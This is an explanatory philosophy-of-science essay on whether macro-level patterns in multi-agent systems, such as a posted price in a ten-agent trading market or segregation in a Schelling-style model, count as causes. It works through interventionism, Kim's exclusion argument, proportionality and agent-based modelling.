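# Causal powers of macro-level patterns in multi-agent AI systems

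## What is a macro-level pattern, and what would it mean for one to be a cause?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs, or agents, that act in a shared environment and respond to one another. Some agents are short trading rules, while others run on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more text, which can also read messages, write replies and operate other software. When many agents run together, regularities form that don't belong to any single agent. For example, a price may settle at some level, a group may converge on one name for an object, or a wave of selling may spread through a market.

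People who watch these systems readily describe their regularities as causes. They say that the fall in the price set off the selling, or that the convention made newcomers conform. A sceptic answers that the agents did all of it, and that "the convention" is just shorthand for what they did. This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, and the example of a very small market is enough to separate the two.

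### Ten agents and a price

Ten trading agents each hold one lot of an asset and watch its posted price. Each agent's rule is to sell once the price has fallen by more than 2%. Each sale lowers the price by 0.5% of its starting value. An outside shock makes some agents sell first, regardless of the rule.

If four agents sell first, the price falls by 2.0%. That is not more than 2%, so nobody else sells. If five sell first, the price falls by 2.5%, the other five all sell, and the fall ends at 5%.

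| Agents that sell first | Possible sets of first sellers | First fall | Final fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 176 | 0% to 1.5% | same as the first fall |
| 4 | 210 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 252 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 6 to 10 | 386 | 3.0% to 5% | 5% |

The microstate of this market is the full state of every agent and of the environment at one moment. At the start, almost the only thing that varies is which of the ten agents sell first, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of first sellers. The number of first sellers is a macro variable, a quantity computed from the microstate that leaves out some of its detail (here, the sellers' identities). A rule that groups many microstates into one macrostate is a coarse-graining. Counting the first sellers sorts the 1,024 sets into eleven groups. A coarser rule separates the 638 sets with five or more first sellers from the 386 with four or fewer, and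 knowing which group a set is in is enough to tell whether the full fall will happen.

A macro-level pattern is a regularity in macro variables that persists while the individual agents' states change. One example is "A first fall of more than 2% ends as a fall of 5%", which still holds if any first seller is replaced by another agent.

Complexity scientists require something similar before they call a pattern emergent. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) require at least a new, smaller description that "screens off" microscopic details, meaning that the details add nothing to the prediction once the coarse description is known. They give the example of an economy, where forecasters can imperfectly anticipate a recession from stock prices, unemployment and interest rates without following every individual.

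The count of first sellers also cannot change unless some agent's state changes. Philosophers call this relation supervenience, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) sums up as "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* explains that the same relation can be described as determination, because the complete state of the agents determines the count. A notebook page titled *Emergent Properties* gives a short proof that supervenience amounts to the high-level property being a function of the low-level one. Any macro variable in the sense used here is computed from the microstate, so it supervenes on the microstate.

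The behavior of the individual agents determines the macro-level pattern, but not the other way around. Knowing that five of ten agents sold first, for example, leaves 252 possibilities for which five they were. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) describes the same asymmetry in brains. The exact spiking time of every neuron determines whether a 30 Hz rhythm is present, but the presence of the rhythm doesn't determine the spiking times.

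### Setting a variable from outside

Five sales make up a sales count of five rather than cause it, and the same is true of any whole and its parts. The better question is whether the macro variable at one time makes a difference to something that happens later. Answering it requires an account of what "makes a difference" means.

The account of causation that fits best says, very roughly, that if C causes E, then manipulating C in the right way should be a way of changing E (*Causation and Manipulability*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The right way is an intervention, which sets C from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The notation do(X = x), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an intervention that sets the variable X to the value x. Any process with the right causal features can be an intervention, even if no person is involved.

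Working out what an intervention would do requires a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, which holds the flame at "low" whatever the gas level. To represent this, we replace the flame's equation with "flame = low" and leave the other equations alone. The meat comes out rare, but the gas knob stays where it was, because changing a variable changes its effects and not its causes.

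Three equations describe the ten-agent market. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the shock makes agent $i$ sell first and 0 otherwise. Let $F$ be the posted fall in percent after those first sales. Let $r_i$ be 1 if agent $i$ sells in response and 0 otherwise, and let $T$ be the total number of sales.

$$F = 0.5\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i \qquad r_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_i = 0 \text{ and } F > 2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad T = \sum_{i=1}^{10}(s_i + r_i)$$

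Suppose one agent sells first. Without intervention, the market records a fall of 0.5% and no other agent sells. But if a fault in the price feed displays a fall of 2.5%, the nine remaining agents sell. This fault is the intervention do(F = 2.5), which removes the first equation and leaves the other two unchanged. An intervention can also prevent sales. If five agents sell first but the display is stuck at 1%, the total stays at five sales instead of reaching ten.

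The faulty feed meets the philosopher of science James Woodward's conditions for an intervention. Two of these conditions, which are listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are that the intervention alone fixes the variable and that it affects the outcome only through that variable. A drug trial fails the second if patients recover because they were given a pill, whatever it contained. Ordering four more agents to sell would also fail it. The order would increase the posted fall from 0.5% to 2.5%, but the four sales would also add directly to the total, so not all of the change in the total would come through the price.

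### Three claims that travel together

Someone who calls a pattern "causally real" may have any of these in mind:

- The pattern predicts what follows.
- Changing the pattern changes what follows.
- The pattern adds something that a full account of the agents leaves out.

Prediction without control is common. A barometer reading $X$ predicts a storm $Y$ because atmospheric pressure drives both, and moving the needle by hand does nothing to the weather. In symbols,

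$$P(Y \mid X = x) \neq P(Y), \qquad P(Y \mid \operatorname{do}(X = x)) = P(Y).$$

The left-hand formula is about observing a value, and the right-hand one is about setting it. Much of what people notice in groups of agents is only evidence of the first kind. For example, a researcher might log a collective quantity, find that it predicts the agents' next moves, and conclude that it drives them. The conclusion may be right, but the researcher can't tell from the log whether it is without further assumptions about what else affects the agents.

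In the ten-agent market, prediction is certain, because five or more first sellers always means a 5% fall. Control holds too, as the faulty feed shows. The claim that the pattern adds something fails, at least on its plain reading, because anyone can compute the final price from the list of first sellers, the selling rule and the effect of each sale, with no further facts about "the market". A record of a single run, in which agents 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9 happened to sell first, does leave out the fact that 251 other sets of five would have had the same result. But an account of the agents that includes their rules contains that fact, even if someone has to count the sets to find it.

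So changing a pattern can change what happens next, even if the pattern is nothing more than the agents and what they do. Philosophers disagree about whether such a pattern can count as a cause. According to the exclusion argument, if the agents are sufficient for the outcome, the pattern does not cause it. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, holds that standard versions of this argument rest on mistaken assumptions. Whether or not the argument succeeds, a person who can tamper with the display can start or stop the selling.

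The framework also requires a causal claim to name something that could have taken another value. "The posted fall was 2.5%, and had it been 2.0% no further agent would have sold" meets this requirement. "The market's pattern caused the crash" doesn't yet meet it, because a regularity has no values to set.

### Weak and strong emergence

The word "emergence" tends to blur control with addition, so it needs some care. The philosopher David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, separated two uses of it. A phenomenon is weakly emergent if truths about it are unexpected, given the principles that govern the parts. It is strongly emergent if those truths cannot be deduced from truths about the parts even in principle. His clear case of the weak kind without the strong comes from cellular automata, grids of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules. Shapes called gliders travel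 across some of these grids. Few people would guess this from the rules, yet it follows from the rules and the starting grid by plain calculation. (Mark Bedau's theory of weak emergence builds on that need to run the calculation.)

Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, draws the line differently, counting emergence as Weak if it is compatible with a world in which everything is fundamentally physical and as Strong if it is not. The two divisions are similar enough for our purpose here, since both count emergence as strong only if it would require adding something to what is fundamental in nature.

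Chalmers thought consciousness was the only clear case of strong emergence. He argued that a being who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could in principle deduce the facts about economies. He did not find radical downward causation, in which a high-level configuration has consequences that don't follow from the low-level laws, incoherent. But he knew of no compelling evidence for it outside consciousness, and he named quantum measurement as the most likely place to look.

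In the ten-agent market, the posted price influences the agents, and one could call that influence "downward", but it needs no special law because the price appears in the agents' own rule. Likewise, when trading programs or language-model agents read a shared figure, their response to it is part of how each agent works. None of the cases considered here requires strong emergence, and whether a macro variable is a cause doesn't depend on it.

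Two looser uses of "emergence" can cause confusion. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, as gold is shiny but a gold atom is not. Chalmers had rejected a similar definition as too broad, because file cabinets and decks of cards would meet it. Krakauer and colleagues complain that in writing about language models, "emergent" often just means that an ability appeared suddenly when the model got bigger. This use has little to do with collective patterns among agents.

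### Who can see the pattern

Whether a macro variable can be set separately depends a good deal on which of three kinds of pattern it describes. A published aggregate is a collective quantity that some mechanism records and shows to the agents, as an exchange does with a price. An unobserved pattern is a collective regularity that no agent sees as a whole. An apparent pattern comes from a common cause, a single factor that makes the agents behave alike without any interaction between them. When many agents are copies of one model, the obvious candidate for a common cause is their shared weights, the learned numbers that determine how a language model responds.

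Published aggregates, such as a posted price, are the easy case because the record is separate from the sales that moved it. The price is posted after the first sales and before the later ones, and it can be wrong, late or frozen without any change in the sales. McKenzie's example of a gas in an insulated cylinder has the same feature. Molecules exert a force on the piston when they hit it, and slowly pushing the piston in raises their average kinetic energy. Neither effect is mysterious, because the piston is a separate object that one can move directly.

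A posted price is an easy case because it is recorded in the environment, but this also limits what the case proves. The price summarises the agents, but the record is part of the microstate, so when it affects the agents, one part of the microstate is acting on other parts. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that macro-level patterns are causes.

Unobserved patterns are harder to manipulate. Suppose the ten agents have no price display and sit in a ring, where each sees only its two neighbours and sells once both of them have sold. The number of first sellers is still a valid macro variable, but there is no record of it to alter. The only way to set it to five is to make five particular agents sell, and the outcome depends on which five. If every second agent sells first, each of the others has two neighbours that have sold, so all ten end up selling. If the five sit side by side,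 nobody else sells. Of the 252 possible sets of five, only 2 lead to all ten selling.

An intervention on a macro-level variable is ambiguous when its effect depends on which microstate realises it. The term goes back to Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. The standard example is total cholesterol, which is the sum of low-density and high-density lipoproteins. An instruction to change the total does not specify which of the two to change. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) attributes part of an old dispute over diet and heart disease to this variable.

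The direction of causation between two averages, as well as the size of the effect, can depend on which actions are available. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) considers four quantities, where X₁ influences Y₁ and Y₂ influences X₂, and averages the two X's and the two Y's. Changing the X average through X₁ changes the Y average, but changing it through X₂ does not. Someone who can change only Y₂ will find that the Y average affects the X average.

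One remedy, which *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) adopts, is to state how a change in the aggregate is spread over its components. In the ring, making five randomly chosen agents sell has a definite effect: all ten sell with probability 2/252, or about 0.8%. Making every second agent sell has a different effect. If the posted price is restored and the ten agents are interchangeable, the choice of agents doesn't affect the final price, which is why "any five will do" needed no qualification earlier.

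A common cause can produce the same pattern without any interaction between agents. For example, ten copies of one language model, each running alone, might read the same alarming headline and sell, lowering the price by 5%. From a distance, this looks the same as a sell-off in which the agents influence each other. An observer who saw three copies sell could confidently predict that the other seven would too. But forcing three to sell on a quiet day would not affect the rest, so the early sales predict the later ones without causing them.

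We can distinguish the two markets by stopping one agent from selling. In the market where five first sellers set off the others through the posted price, if one of the five is stopped, the others don't sell either, and total sales fall from ten to four. Among the isolated copies, stopping one agent reduces the total only to nine.

Real systems will often mix the two, as the ten-agent market does. The posted price explains why the remaining agents sell when they do. They all sell at the same point, with none waiting until 3% or 4%, because they share the 2% rule.

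## Do the individual agents leave any causal work for the pattern to do?

A sceptic can accept that the posted price starts or stops the selling, but doubt that the number of agents that sold first, which the price summarises, has any effect of its own. If agents 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9 have sold, then five agents have sold, and it is hard to see what effect that total could have beyond the effects of the individual sales.

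The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this suspicion into the exclusion argument. He applied it to the mind, asking how a decision can move an arm if the neurons already move it. The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to minds, and Blanchard (2023), in *The causal efficacy of composites*, notes that it applies equally to biological and social properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes a principle that to exist is to have causal powers. On that principle, we would have reason to deny that a pattern without causal powers exists.

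### Kim's argument, with sellers in place of neurons

The argument needs four premises:

1. Supervenience: the macro property can't change unless something at the lower level changes.
2. Distinctness: the macro property isn't identical to the lower-level state that realises it, because other states could have realised it too.
3. Sufficiency: the lower-level state is enough to bring about the effect.
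4. No systematic double causation: the effects of macro properties don't routinely have two separate sufficient causes.

In the ten-agent market, the macro property is "five agents sold first", the lower-level state is the list of which five, and the effect is that all ten end up selling. The number can't change unless the list does. Since 252 different lists contain five agents, the number isn't identical to any one of them. Given the selling rule and the effect of each sale on the price, the list determines that the other five will sell. So either the number is a second complete cause of the same sell-off, or it isn't a cause. Kim thinks the first option is too implausible.

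Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* illustrates the appeal of this reasoning with a boy from a Ray Bradbury novel. The boy stands in a cupola at dawn and orders the town to wake up, and the lights come on and the courthouse clock booms. But the clock's cogwheels and clapper already guarantee the boom, so his orders contribute nothing. If Kim is right, the number of first sellers contributes nothing either.

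The comparison is imperfect because the clock would still boom without the boy, but removing the five means removing at least one of the sales. Most replies to Kim draw on this difference.

### What it costs to deny a premise

A macro variable must supervene on the facts about individual agents. Two markets with identical lists of first sellers can't differ in how many agents sold first, whereas a dualist can say that two people with identical brains might differ in mind.

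A more attractive option is to give up distinctness. One could say that, on this occasion, the pattern of five agents selling was nothing more than those particular five selling. The pattern would then be a cause because the agents are, but it would do no causal work of its own. Kim's argument allows this, since it concludes only that properties we can't reduce to lower-level ones are powerless. This option also leaves out the general property that all 252 lists share, which is the one people usually mean when they say that five sales would have been enough.

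To deny sufficiency, someone would have to show that the agents' states and rules leave some of their behaviour undetermined and that the number of sellers determines it. This would be strong emergence. Randomness in the agents isn't enough to show this. A language-model agent that picks its words partly by chance might sell with probability 0.9, but whether it sells is then settled by chance rather than by the number of sellers.

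The remaining option is to accept double causation, which seems to require giving up the least. Kim claimed that his argument relies on a perfectly intuitive understanding of causation. The three experiments in Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo's *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* found little support for this, since laypeople were willing to count both a property and its realisers as causes. Still, this kind of double causation is odd. When two members of a firing squad hit the same victim, we can ask whether the victim would have died if only one had fired, but we can't ask what the list would have done without the number. In a passage quoted in Baumgartner's *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, Kim objects that the macro property would have to "ride piggyback on physical causal chains", and that supervenience alone doesn't entitle it to do so.

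A trading agent is itself a pattern in the activity of computer chips, so the argument may apply to agents too. If the list of sales leaves no causal work for the number, the states of the chips leave none for the agents, and so on down to particles. Several philosophers take this as a sign that the argument proves too much, although Kim tried to show that it doesn't generalise in this way. *Emergence in Ontic Structural Realism* (Dvořák, 2023) describes James Ladyman and Don Ross's more radical view that fundamental physics contains no causation at all, and that causes appear only at the levels the other sciences study. Even without this view, a sceptic who gives all the causal work to the agents and none to their patterns needs a reason to stop at the agents, and Kim's premises don't provide one.

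### Causes that fit their effects

Stephen Yablo replies that something can be enough for an effect without being its cause. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at all red things and nothing else, and it pecks at a scarlet target. The target's being scarlet was enough for the peck, but citing scarlet as the cause wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson target. Yablo says that "red" is proportional to the effect and "scarlet" is too specific. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), he makes a modest claim, that red is the better cause to cite, and a bold one, that "the scarlet caused the peck" is false.

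He defines proportionality in terms of screening off. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. A proportional cause screens off every more specific version of itself, and no less specific version screens it off, so it includes all the detail the effect required and no more.

In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, Christian List and Peter Menzies give a related test that is easier to apply. Under their test, F makes a difference to G if G is present in every relevantly similar situation with F and absent in every relevantly similar situation without F. They imagine a drug that cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more. A patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg, rather than exactly 150 mg, made the difference, because 200 mg would also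 have worked.

The sellers are like the milligrams. If we treat all 1,024 possible sets of first sellers as relevantly similar, we can check each candidate against the outcome that all ten agents sell:

| Candidate cause | Sets that have it | Do all ten always sell when it is present? | Do all ten never sell when it is absent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly agents 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9 sell first | 1 | Yes | No, 637 other sets also lead to ten sales |
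| Exactly five agents sell first | 252 | Yes | No, six or more also work |
| At least five sell first | 638 | Yes | Yes |
| At least four sell first | 848 | No, the 210 sets of four fail | Yes |

Only "at least five" passes both tests. The full list of sellers and "exactly five" fail for the same reason as scarlet. "Exactly five" is also a macro property, so being a macro property isn't enough to pass.

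Yablo originally tied his proposal to the relation between a general property, such as red, and its specific forms, such as scarlet. *Crimson brain, red mind* objects that mental and physical properties don't stand in this relation, partly because a specific form can't belong to more than one general property. The list of sellers has the same problem, because it is both a way for five agents to sell and a way for agent 9 to sell. List and Menzies avoid the objection because their test doesn't mention the relation.

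### Swapping the five sellers

List and Menzies go further than rescuing the macro cause. They argue that a macro property can exclude its own realiser. This happens when the macro property makes a difference to the effect and the link is insensitive to realisation, meaning that the effect survives at least some small changes in how the macro property comes about. If M is the macro property, N its actual realiser, B the effect, and $f_{\neg N}(w)$ the set of situations closest to the actual one in which N is absent, the condition is

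$$f_{\neg N}(w)\cap M\cap B\neq\varnothing .$$

Let M be "at least five sell first" and N the list 1, 3, 4, 7, 9. There are 25 ways to swap one of these five agents for one of the other five, and all ten agents still sell after every swap, so the effect doesn't depend on N. A swap changes two agents, so it isn't the closest alternative if we measure closeness by how many agents behave differently. Changing one agent gives ten alternatives. In five of them, a first seller holds back, leaving four, and there is no sell-off. In the other five, an extra agent joins the first sellers, making six, and all ten sell. The condition holds either way.

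Their real-world example has the same structure. Richard Andersen's team at Caltech recorded from neurons that encode a monkey's intention to reach for something, and predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets it would reach for. The recorded signals were average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing give the same average. List and Menzies conclude that the intention, not the exact sequence, made the difference to the reach.

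Agent 9 can still be a cause of the sell-off. The exclusion applies only to the complete list, and agent 9's sale is one part of what realises the five. Stopping agent 9 would prevent the sell-off.

The verdict depends on which alternatives we allow. Suppose the outside shock could have been weaker but not stronger. Then the closest alternatives to the list are the five in which one seller holds back, and none of them leads to a sell-off. The list then passes the test too, so the list and the macro property are both causes. List and Menzies accept such cases, and they prove that the two kinds of cause can coexist when the effect would disappear under any nearby change of realiser. They also accept that context and the habits of a discipline determine which alternatives count. This seems to me the weakest part of the account, since a sceptic can choose different alternatives.

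In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jens Jäger raises two objections to the account, builds an alternative on Yablo's earlier work, and doubts that difference-making refutes the exclusion principle.

In the ring, where agents wait for both neighbours to sell, the swap gives the opposite result. Suppose agents 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 sell first, and the other five follow. If agent 10 sells first instead of agent 9, agents 8 and 9 wait for each other, and the selling stops at eight. Every other one-for-one swap also stops the selling early, so the fact that five agents sold first doesn't make the difference.

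In the ring, all ten agents end up selling exactly when no two neighbours both hold back at the start. This condition holds for 123 different sets of initial sellers, including the original five with or without agent 2, so the exact list is not all that matters. The condition ignores a good deal of detail, so it is a macro property too, although no agent can see it and a person who only counted sellers would miss it.

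### Can anyone set the number while leaving the agents alone?

Woodward's account, which defines causes by what interventions would change, seems to allow patterns to have effects. Woodward has said that it captures how a property can have effects even though it supervenes on something else. Michael Baumgartner replied that Woodward's 2003 definitions imply that such a property cannot have effects.

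The problem comes from Woodward's rule that an intervention on X may affect Y only through X. He also requires the intervention to be statistically independent of any other cause of Y that lies on a route bypassing X. To raise the number of first sellers from one to five, we have to make four more agents sell, and their sales themselves affect what happens next. A clean intervention would change the number while every agent's behaviour stayed fixed, which is impossible. So there are no interventions on the number, and by Woodward's definition it causes nothing.

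Baumgartner points out that this argument, unlike Kim's, doesn't require the lower-level causes to be sufficient for the effect. It therefore also covers agents that act partly at random.

The faulty feed changed the display without changing the list of first sellers. This is the separation Baumgartner requires, so his objection does not apply to the posted price, at least at this level of description. It does apply to quantities that have no separate record, such as the number of sellers in the ring.

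Blanchard shows that the objection also applies to ordinary causes, such as firing a gun at close range and killing someone. Whether the gun fires depends on the states of its particles, and those states affect the victim's body. Nobody can make the gun fire while holding all its particles fixed, so by the same reasoning the firing didn't cause the death. Blanchard takes this as a sign of a deeper problem for interventionists, whose theory might fail to make sense of any large-scale cause, and not as a reason to dismiss Baumgartner.

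Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, drops the demand to hold the realiser fixed. He argues that an intervention on an upper-level variable changes its realiser at the same time, in a way that fits the new upper-level value, and that the realiser isn't a confounder. This is plausible because experimenters worry about confounders whose effects can be separated from those of the variable they are testing. A drug trial can separate the effect of being given a pill from the effect of what the pill contains, because either can change without the other. The number of sellers can't change while the list stays the same, so no experiment could vary the number and hold the list fixed.

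However, relaxing the rule risks what Blanchard calls over-inclusion, where wholes get credit for what only some of their parts can do. Suppose the exchange posts a 5% fall if agent 3 sells and ignores everyone else. Raising the number of first sellers from zero to ten then sets off a fall every time, so the number looks like a cause under the relaxed rule, even though only agent 3's sale affects the price. Swapping sellers exposes the mistake, because five sellers move the price only if agent 3 is among them. Insensitivity to realisation is therefore a useful extra requirement, and it also guards against ambiguous interventions. Blanchard thinks the general dilemma is still open.

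In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) build what they consider the strongest version of the interventionist exclusion argument, then avoid its conclusion by treating supervenience as probabilistic. This may work for minds and brains, but it won't help with macro variables such as the number of sellers, because a list of the sellers fixes that number with certainty.

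Kim also replies that all of this concerns the wrong notion of causation. By "cause" he means something that generates or produces its effect, which he takes to be a stronger relation than making a difference. In the market, each sale lowers the price by 0.5%, and the fact that there are five sales produces no further drop. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained what production is. If it means only that the cause reliably guarantees the effect, it wrongly counts a man's taking a contraceptive pill as a cause of his not getting pregnant.

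Even if someone gave a good account of production, the two sides would expect the same result from every experiment on the market, including swapping the sellers, stopping agent 9 or breaking the price feed. These results are what matter for controlling a group of agents, and they favour treating "at least five sold first" as a cause.

### Patterns that act on their own parts

Downward causation is the influence of a whole on its parts. Dvořák reports near-universal agreement that it belongs to strong emergence and not to weak emergence. Whether it is exotic, as this classification suggests, depends on the timing of the influence.

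If the number of first sellers made agent 3 sell first, agent 3's sale would help cause itself, because it is one of the five sales counted. The claim also can't be tested, because anyone who sets the number to five by choosing five sellers has already decided whether agent 3 is among them. Baumgartner gives an example of the limiting case, where cause and effect are the same event. Nobody can intervene on the first human step on the Moon to see how it affects Neil Armstrong's step off the lunar module. A number and one of its contributors aren't identical, but they overlap enough to create the same kind of problem.

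With a delay, the trouble goes away. If $N_t$ is the number of agents that have sold by step $t$, and $a_{i,t+1}$ records what agent $i$ does at the next step, the claim becomes

$$N_t \rightarrow F_t \rightarrow a_{i,t+1},$$

where $F_t$ is the posted fall. No event appears on both sides of an arrow. Agent 3 can even be among the early sellers and later respond to the fall that it helped to cause, perhaps by buying back, because its sale at one step and its purchase at another are different events. People often describe this as a loop between the market and the agents, but over time it is a chain. Each link runs through ordinary machinery, such as an exchange's price record or, in the ring, what each agent can see of its neighbours.

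The claim that "the convention makes the agents conform" could mean that what most agents did yesterday affects what one of them does today. That reading is unobjectionable, and experiments can test whether it is true. The claim is suspect if it means that the agents' current conformity causes itself.

### A simulated agent with 72 logic gates

In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) make the stronger claim that some events have a cause at the macro scale but none below it. They analysed a simulated creature that moves left or right to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. It gets 97.7% of trials right. At the coarse scale, its "brain" has seven elements: two sensors, three hidden elements and two motors. At the fine scale, it has 72 elements, mostly simple logic gates, with between 10 and 17 of them inside each hidden element and motor.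 Four time steps at the fine scale make one at the coarse scale, and the state of a coarse element is the state of its output gate at the end of those four steps.

The action examined is a move to the left, which happens when one motor is on and the other is off. At the fine scale, each motor's output gate has its own cause one step earlier. One gate is on because both of its inputs are on, and the other is off because one of its inputs is off. The two gates share no inputs, so nothing at that step accounts for the combination of their states. At the coarse scale, however, the states of one sensor and two hidden elements one step earlier form a cause of the joint action. This cause carries 0.35 bits of information beyond what the two motors provide separately.

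These results depend on the definition of a cause in integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness. The theory treats all earlier states as equally probable in calculating what a state indicates about its past. It also requires a joint event to have an irreducible cause, one that doesn't split into separate causes of the parts. Kim wouldn't have to accept either rule. He could say that if each motor's state has a sufficient cause, those two causes together are sufficient for the pair.

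The time scale also matters. One coarse step covers four fine steps, so the comparison is between a cause four gate-steps back and causes one gate-step back. In the coarse analysis, the same hidden element is part of the causes of both motor states, and its state is the state of a single output gate. Flipping this gate would be a fine-scale intervention, and might well change both motors. By Woodward's standard, then, the combination could have a common cause among the gates, more than one gate-step back.

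Albantakis and colleagues accept that the gates are sufficient to simulate the creature and predict what it will do. But they disagree with Kim over whether a sequence of sufficient states explains why this action happened. They also designed the gates to reproduce the seven coarse elements, so it remains open how often a network not designed this way would give the same result.

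## How does agent-based modelling explain regularities that emerge from interaction?

An agent-based model is a computer program in which many simulated individuals each follow rules, while the researcher records what happens to the group. Because the researcher wrote the rules, any pattern that appears must come from the agents, their environment and the order in which they act, rather than from an unknown force acting at the level of the group. Such models are therefore useful for studying what explains a pattern and what the pattern itself can explain.

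### Twelve households around a lake

The economist Thomas Schelling built the best-known example of an agent-based model in the early 1970s to study how mild preferences can produce segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of agent occupy squares on a board, and an agent with too few neighbours of its own kind moves to an empty square.

We can work a smaller version by hand. Twelve households live around a lake, so each has two neighbours, and the last household in the row below lives next to the first:

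X O X X O O X O X X O O

To turn this into a model, we need four things:

- **Agents.** Each household has a type, X or O, and a place on the shore.
- **A rule.** A household is content if at least one of its two neighbours is of its own type.
- **A schedule.** One discontented X and one discontented O swap places, then another such pair, until everyone is content.
- **A macro read-out.** After each swap, we compute the share of neighbouring pairs that match.

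At the start, four of the twelve neighbouring pairs match, or 33%. The households in places 1, 2, 7 and 8 are discontented. If 1 swaps with 2, and then 7 with 8, the shore becomes O X X X O O O X X X O O. Everyone is now content, and eight of the twelve pairs match, or 67%. If 1 swaps with 8 instead, everyone is content after one swap, and the arrangement is different but the share is still 67%. Every other order of swaps also gives 67%.

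Each household would have accepted a neighbourhood where half of its neighbours belonged to its own group. Someone who saw only the final arrangement could easily infer that the households wanted to live apart more strongly than any of them did.

### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Joshua Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, turned this way of working into a standard of explanation: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." In symbols, where $Gx$ means that someone has generated the regularity $x$ from the interactions of agents and $Ex$ means that someone has explained its emergence,

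$$\forall x\,(\neg Gx \rightarrow \neg Ex).$$

The standard covers only how a pattern forms. A proof that nobody around the lake would move once the households are in blocks of three would explain why the blocks last, but not how the households got there. Epstein treats equations in the same way. If a population rises and falls exactly as $P(t) = A + B\sin(Ct)$, the formula describes the curve but does not explain how separate individuals produce it.

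A set of rules that can generate a pattern is only a candidate explanation for it, and possibly a poor one. Epstein's example is a well-known set of geometric operations that draws a convincing fern. The operations draw the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, which is not how ferns grow.

Several sets of rules can therefore produce the same regularity. Suppose the households around the lake don't care who lives next door, but a letting agency places similar people beside each other. The shore could end up in exactly the same arrangement. Persuading households to accept any neighbour would prevent the blocks if the households' preferences were the cause, but would do nothing if the agency were. Anyone who wants to control the outcome needs to know which rules produced it, and the macro-level pattern alone can't show this.

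Epstein argues that choosing between rival rule sets requires evidence about individuals, such as from psychology experiments. He also thought that in most of social science, having too many candidates would be a welcome problem. That problem has since become more likely. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) describes a method for evolving agent rules that generate a target pattern, given only some basic parts to build the rules from. This kind of search can find rivals that no researcher would have thought of, but a good match with the target doesn't show which of them is true.

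A model's failure to reproduce a pattern can be more informative than its success. Epstein worked on a model of the Anasazi, who farmed Long House Valley in Arizona until they left around 1300. The team reconstructed the valley's water, soil and droughts hectare by hectare and placed simulated households where real ones had been in the year 800. Rules based only on the environment produced a steep fall in population around 1300, but some simulated households stayed. Epstein infers from this that the valley could still have supported people, and that institutions or culture probably played a part in their leaving.

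The timing of agents' updates can matter as much as the rules they follow. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Nowak and May found that cooperation could persist when players on a grid faced this choice with their neighbours. Huberman and Glance then changed the model so that players no longer all updated simultaneously, and everyone ended up defecting. In a different model, by Epstein, cooperation can survive without simultaneous updating. In a group of AI agents, response times and message queues determine when each agent acts, so two groups with identical agents could end up with different habits.

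### Patterns that nobody can work out without running the model

Epstein came to regret using the word "emergence". He argues that every run of a program corresponds to a logical deduction, so whatever an agent-based model generates can be deduced from its rules. The British philosophers who popularised the word in the 1920s meant strong emergence, which excludes anything that can be deduced this way, so nothing an agent-based model generates is emergent in their sense.

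Mark Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* defines weak emergence for systems whose large-scale properties consist entirely of the states and arrangement of their parts. In such a system, a property that only the whole can have is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from all the micro facts, but only by simulation. Simulation means working through the interactions of the parts step by step, rather than using a formula that gives the answer directly.

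Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, throws off debris in all directions. One has to run it to find out whether it grows forever, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. Under a simpler rule, where any cell next to a living one comes alive, it is obvious without running it that the same pattern grows forever. Bedau stresses that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the Game of Life's steps, so the need to simulate doesn't come from human limitations.

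Some weakly emergent patterns have effects. A glider gun is an arrangement of cells that sends out gliders at regular intervals, and one of Bedau's guns does so every 46 steps. A cell in the gliders' path switches on and off in a repeating rhythm, and Bedau says the gun causes this. He adds that the gun's effects come after it in time and that no rule of the game is broken. Kim's worry about two competing causes doesn't arise for Bedau, because he holds that the gun is nothing more than its cells.

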